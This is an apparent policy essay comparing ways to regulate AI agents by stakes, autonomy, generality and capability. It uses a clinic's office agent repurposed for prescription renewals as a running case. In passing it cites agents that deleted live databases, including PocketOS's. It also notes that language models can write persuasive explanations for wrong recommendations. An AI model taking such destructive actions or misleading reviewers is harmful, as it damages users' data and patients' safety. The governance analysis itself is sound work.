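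Whether the clinic's agent is high-risk depends largely on what it decides. If a doctor has already approved a renewal and the agent only sends it to the pharmacy, the agent is probably doing office work. If it judges whether a patient should stay on a drug, it is probably a medical device, because EU device law covers software intended for treating patients. Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs an outside assessment, which would make the agent high-risk.

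Responsibility depends on who gave the agent this purpose. If the vendor's advertisements show it handling prescriptions, the vendor is responsible as the provider. If the vendor has consistently excluded medical uses, the clinic can become the provider by changing the purpose, as the European Commission points out. The clinic would then have to test and document a system whose model it can't inspect and whose updates it may not control, which few clinics could do well.

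The clinic's system might not count as high-risk, because EU device law lets health institutions make some devices for their own patients without an outside assessment. If it does count, the AI Act's high-risk duties would apply from 2 August 2028, though device law applies already. The Act exempts systems already on the market when those duties begin, until their design changes significantly. Developers update agents so often that somebody would soon have to decide which updates are significant.

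An agent that is not a medical device can still be a safety component of one. The European Commission gives the example of software that helps a gas appliance burn fuel efficiently. Although the software is meant to save energy, it counts as a safety component if a malfunction could cause a fire or release carbon monoxide. Software that only sets heating schedules does not count, because a failure would only cause discomfort or a higher bill. By this reasoning, the office agent could be a safety component if the clinic's prescribing software is a medical device and a wrong entry could harm a patient.

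The Commission wrote this draft before lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component in July. Under the new law, systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience do not have a "safety function". Most office agents fit that description, but White & Case indicate that the exclusion applies only if a system's failure would not create health or safety risks.

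The EU's approach does not cover large losses in ordinary businesses. Car rental is not among the areas it lists as high-risk, and the European Commission does not count purely financial loss as endangering people or property. If PocketOS's agent had deleted the company's live database in Europe, the high-risk rules would probably not have applied.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also starts from stakes. It defines "high-impact" AI as systems that could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields, including healthcare, hiring and loan decisions. Businesses that develop such systems, or offer products and services built on them, must manage the risks, explain results as far as they can, and provide human oversight. A clinic that only uses an agent internally may therefore have no duties under the Act, even if the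 clinic made the agent dangerous. Fines are at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any for at least a year.

### Whether a clinician can review the reasoning

US law gives human review much more weight. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must work from medical information rather than analyse images or signals, and it must support a health professional's decision. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

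A program that suggests a dose and shows the doctor the guideline and test results behind the suggestion may qualify for the exclusion. The eye-screening device can't, because it analyses images. A chatbot that advises patients doesn't qualify either, since the exclusion covers only software for professionals.

The FDA loosened its interpretation in January 2026. Its earlier guidance treated software that gave a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. This is reasonable because adding a worse option would not help, but a doctor who sees only one answer may think less about alternatives.

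The FDA's test is whether a clinician *can* review the reasoning, but a busy clinician may not do so. A language model can also write a persuasive explanation for a wrong recommendation. The exclusion therefore assumes that clinicians will catch errors, but nobody has to measure whether they do.

If the clinic's agent issues renewals itself, no clinician reviews its reasoning first, so it would not qualify for this exclusion. But the same 2016 law excludes software for the administrative support of a health facility, which is roughly what the vendor sells. The FDA looks mainly at the use a product's maker intends, and it generally leaves doctors free to use products in other ways. So possibly neither the vendor nor the clinic would need the FDA's permission. State law would probably fill part of this gap, because prescribing normally requires a licence, and Utah had to waive its rules to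 allow its pilots.

### Rules triggered by generality

The EU also regulates the models that AI systems are built on. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks but general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

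Stricter duties apply to models that could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model could do so if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers of these models must test them for serious risks and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

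In the clinic's case, these rules apply to the company that trained the model, which may not be the company that sells the agent. They apply the same way whether the agent renews prescriptions or books meeting rooms. The clinic could benefit indirectly, because the agent's vendor should receive information about the model's limits. But the model's developer has no duty to find out whether a clinic has connected the model to a prescribing system, and could hardly test every connection of this kind in advance.

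### Rules triggered by autonomy

Driving has the most developed rules based on autonomy. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) defines six levels, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automated driving | Drives |
| 1 | Assists with one function | Drives |
| 2 | Combines several automated functions | Stays engaged throughout |
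| 3 | Drives under certain conditions | Stays ready to take over |
| 4 | Drives under specific conditions | Nothing while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives under all conditions | Nothing |

Several jurisdictions regulate cars by their level on this scale or by a similar distinction. California requires permits for testing or deploying cars at level 3 and above on public roads, but not at level 2. Germany has allowed level 4 vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021, if a human technical supervisor can switch them off remotely. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a similar distinction without using the SAE numbers. When an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is generally not liable for how it drives, and a company is responsible instead.

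Autonomy works well as a regulatory trigger for cars because their generality and stakes hardly vary. Every car does the same job, and any car can kill someone. Office agents with the same level of autonomy might rename files or renew prescriptions, so a regulator would learn very little from the level alone.

Even for cars, the scale measures generality as well as autonomy, because levels 4 and 5 differ only in the range of conditions in which the car can drive. The scale also has a weak point at level 2, where a manufacturer can sell a very capable system without a driverless permit as long as a human driver remains responsible. The rules then depend on that driver paying attention, which gets harder as the system improves.

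None of these laws applies to the clinic. A similar law for prescribing might require a permit once the agent could renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. It would also have to specify the permitted drugs and patients, because a level of autonomy that is acceptable for skin cream may not be acceptable for blood thinners.

### Weighing stakes and autonomy together

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to consider how much error is acceptable in a task, which data and systems the agent can reach, whether it can change things or only read them, whether its actions can be undone, and how freely it acts. It then advises them to limit the agent's permissions and decide where a person must approve an action.

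This advice fits the deletions of live data well, because those losses depended on what the agents could access. The clinic would also get the advice at the right time, before connecting the agent. A clinic that followed it might let the agent read prescriptions and draft renewals but not issue them. However, the framework sets no maximum error rate, and because it is voluntary, a careless clinic can ignore it.

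Rabanser and colleagues propose that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from an isolated trial to real work, much as an aircraft needs certification before it enters service. They don't specify the scores.

The expected-loss formula suggests one way to set limits on an agent's error rate. Suppose the clinic will accept one dangerous renewal reaching a patient per 10,000 decisions. If nobody reviews the agent's decisions, no more than one in 10,000 can be dangerous. If a doctor catches 70% of the dangerous ones, the limit loosens to about one in 3,000. But if the doctor catches only 13.6%, the share that Anthropic's testers caught, the limit is one in 8,640, barely looser than with no review. A regulator should therefore relax the limit according to a measured catch rate,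 not just because a reviewer exists.

Rabanser and colleagues also warn that developers could raise an agent's score without fixing its failures, and that companies could use a good score to justify deploying an agent too early. A clinic that relied on an airline customer-service test, for example, would learn little about how well the agent prescribes.

### Aguirre's five tiers

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes rules that tighten as a system combines more of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He fears that systems with all three will become too capable for people to control. Narayanan's claim has stakes in place of intelligence, and he expects agents with all three of his properties to fail because they are unreliable.

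Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. It also counts if someone could easily make it do so. A system is strongly general if it can do a wide range of tasks it was not specifically trained for and learn new ones. It is strongly intelligent if it performs as well as human experts on its best tasks or, if it is a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

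| Tier | Trigger | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Depend on risk and use, and may include a safety case that national authorities approve |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | A safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below authorised levels, and independent audits, both with national approval |
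| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Get approval for a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees this limit on risk, and proof of cybersecurity, human control, a kill switch nobody can remove, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
| RT-4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

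A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aguirre wants its guarantees to consist of a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. He hopes developers will eventually prove some safety properties mathematically, though he says this is now possible only for quite short programs and simple properties. Tests alone can't provide such a guarantee for a general agent, so RT-3 might in practice amount to a ban for some time.

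Aguirre also proposes strict liability for developers of systems strong in all three properties, so an injured person would not have to prove negligence. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, uses relatively little computing power, or is safe and controllable. Aguirre intends these rules to discourage companies from combining all three properties until they can do so safely.

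Oddly, the tiers can impose stricter rules on an agent that takes meeting notes than on a car that can kill a pedestrian. Aguirre lists driverless cars as autonomous but not general, so Waymo's cars belong in RT-2 if they also count as expert drivers. The clinic's agent is general and can easily be made autonomous. If it runs on one of the best current models, it probably counts as intelligent too, which puts it in RT-3, as it did when the agent only took meeting notes.

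Connecting the agent to the prescribing system changes nothing in this scheme, because stakes are not one of the three properties. Requiring a doctor's approval also changes nothing if the clinic could easily switch that requirement off. The scheme puts the duties on the developer before the clinic gets the agent, which helps if the model itself is dangerous but is less useful for preventing a clinic's mistake. Aguirre accepts part of this criticism and suggests that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

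### Profiles and certificates

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each system a profile instead of a single tier, adding a fourth dimension, goal complexity, to autonomy, efficacy and generality. Goal complexity rises when an agent has to break a task into parts and balance them against each other. A Waymo car scores 4 because it has to weigh safety, speed and comfort, while ChatGPT-3.5 scores 3.

The full profiles suggest different rules for the two systems, a difference that a single risk score would hide. Waymo's car scores higher on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, so a regulator would want to monitor it continuously and be able to intervene, but could concentrate on driving. ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher only on generality. Its individual actions need less monitoring, but its problems can spread across many kinds of work, and no single industry's regulator would see that spread.

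Kasirzadeh and Gabriel favour regularly reassessing each deployment, because new tools or a new setting can change an agent's profile. The clinic's agent clearly needs reassessment, but its efficacy score might rise very little, since any harm would still depend on what a pharmacist and a patient do. If writing letters counts as a minor effect through people and issuing prescriptions as an intermediate one, the score rises only from 2 to 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the scale a rough guide that needs analysis of each sector, and a regulator would certainly need that analysis here.

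Feng and colleagues propose a more formal check, an "autonomy certificate" that states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and evidence that it stays at or below a given level. The body, perhaps a government institute or a nonprofit, would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

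To find an agent's level, testers would first run it with no user available. If it reaches a set success rate, it is at the highest level, where the user only observes. If it doesn't, they would let a user approve or reject its actions, then give advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. This works for an agent that stops and waits for approval, since it can't finish alone. But an agent that never asks for help and often fails would also miss the highest level, although it may be the most dangerous agent to leave alone. The test therefore partly measures competence instead of autonomy.

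A certificate covers only a particular model, set of tools and environment. Feng and colleagues explain that adding a tool, such as one that can change a database, can invalidate it. If the office agent had a certificate, giving it access to the prescribing system would probably invalidate the certificate. The clinic would have made the change, but the developer would have to apply for a new certificate, so the scheme would also need a way for the clinic to notify the developer.

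### The clinic's agent under each rule

| Rule or proposal | What matters in this case | Who has the duty | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | A medical purpose | The vendor if it promotes medical use, otherwise probably the clinic | From 2 August 2028 |
| EU model rules | The model's generality and computing power | The model's developer | Since August 2025 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Use in healthcare | Businesses that offer the AI for that use, perhaps not the clinic | Since January 2026 |
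| FDA device rules | Intended medical use that a clinician can't review | The vendor if it intends that use, otherwise perhaps nobody | Before sale |
| SAE levels and vehicle laws | Nothing, since the agent doesn't drive | Nobody | Never |
| Singapore's framework | Stakes, access and autonomy | The clinic, voluntarily | Before connecting the agent |
| Princeton proposal | Whether the agent acts without review | The clinic | Before the pilot ends |
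| Aguirre's tiers | Autonomy, generality and intelligence | The developer | Before training and release |
| Agent profiles | A changed tool or setting | Not specified | When the clinic connects the agent |
| Autonomy certificates | A changed tool or setting | The developer | Before the agent uses its new access |

Of the binding rules here, only the EU's high-risk rules clearly cover a clinic that gives an agent a new purpose, and they don't apply until August 2028. Until then, the clinic has to rely mostly on older law about medical devices, prescribing and negligence, written without such agents in mind.

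### Tiering by use or by capability

The best reason to set tiers by use is that use largely determines the harm, so the strictest rules apply only where mistakes would do serious damage. A system is also easier to test when its use is defined.

But a general agent's use can change in an afternoon, long after anyone assessed it. The European Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it, but somebody has to notice a new use first. Tiering rules by use can also put the heaviest duties on the organisation least able to meet them. Safe deployment needs both the clinic's knowledge of its patients and the developer's knowledge of the model.

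Tiering by capability puts the duties on a few developers, who have money, expertise and access to the model. Regulators can act before release and don't have to predict every use. The argument for this approach is strong when the danger comes from what the model itself can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because a rule for clinics or banks would not prevent that.

The argument for stricter rules on more capable models is weaker when the danger is ordinary error, since such a model may make fewer prescribing mistakes than a weaker one. Simple systems can also be dangerous. For example, an insulin pump with very little intelligence can deliver a fatal dose.

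Capability is also hard to measure, so laws often use computing power as a substitute. Aguirre acknowledges that this substitute gets worse with time, citing a study in which the computation needed to reach a given level of image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If language models improved at that rate, a capability that took 10²⁷ operations would take about 10²⁵ five years later. A model as capable as those Aguirre wants to ban today would then barely reach the EU's threshold for stricter duties. A compute threshold can also miss very capable narrow systems. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

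The EU already uses both kinds of tier, but its model rules apply only to the developer, and its use rules depend on someone reporting that the use has changed. For the clinic, a check when the agent connects to the electronic prescribing network might work better. The network could refuse the agent's credentials until the vendor and the clinic had shown which drugs the agent may renew, how often it errs and who reviews its decisions. Banks could do the same for payments. This would not work for email, because an office agent needs to send messages all day and a mail server can't easily distinguish a meeting invitation from dangerous medical advice.
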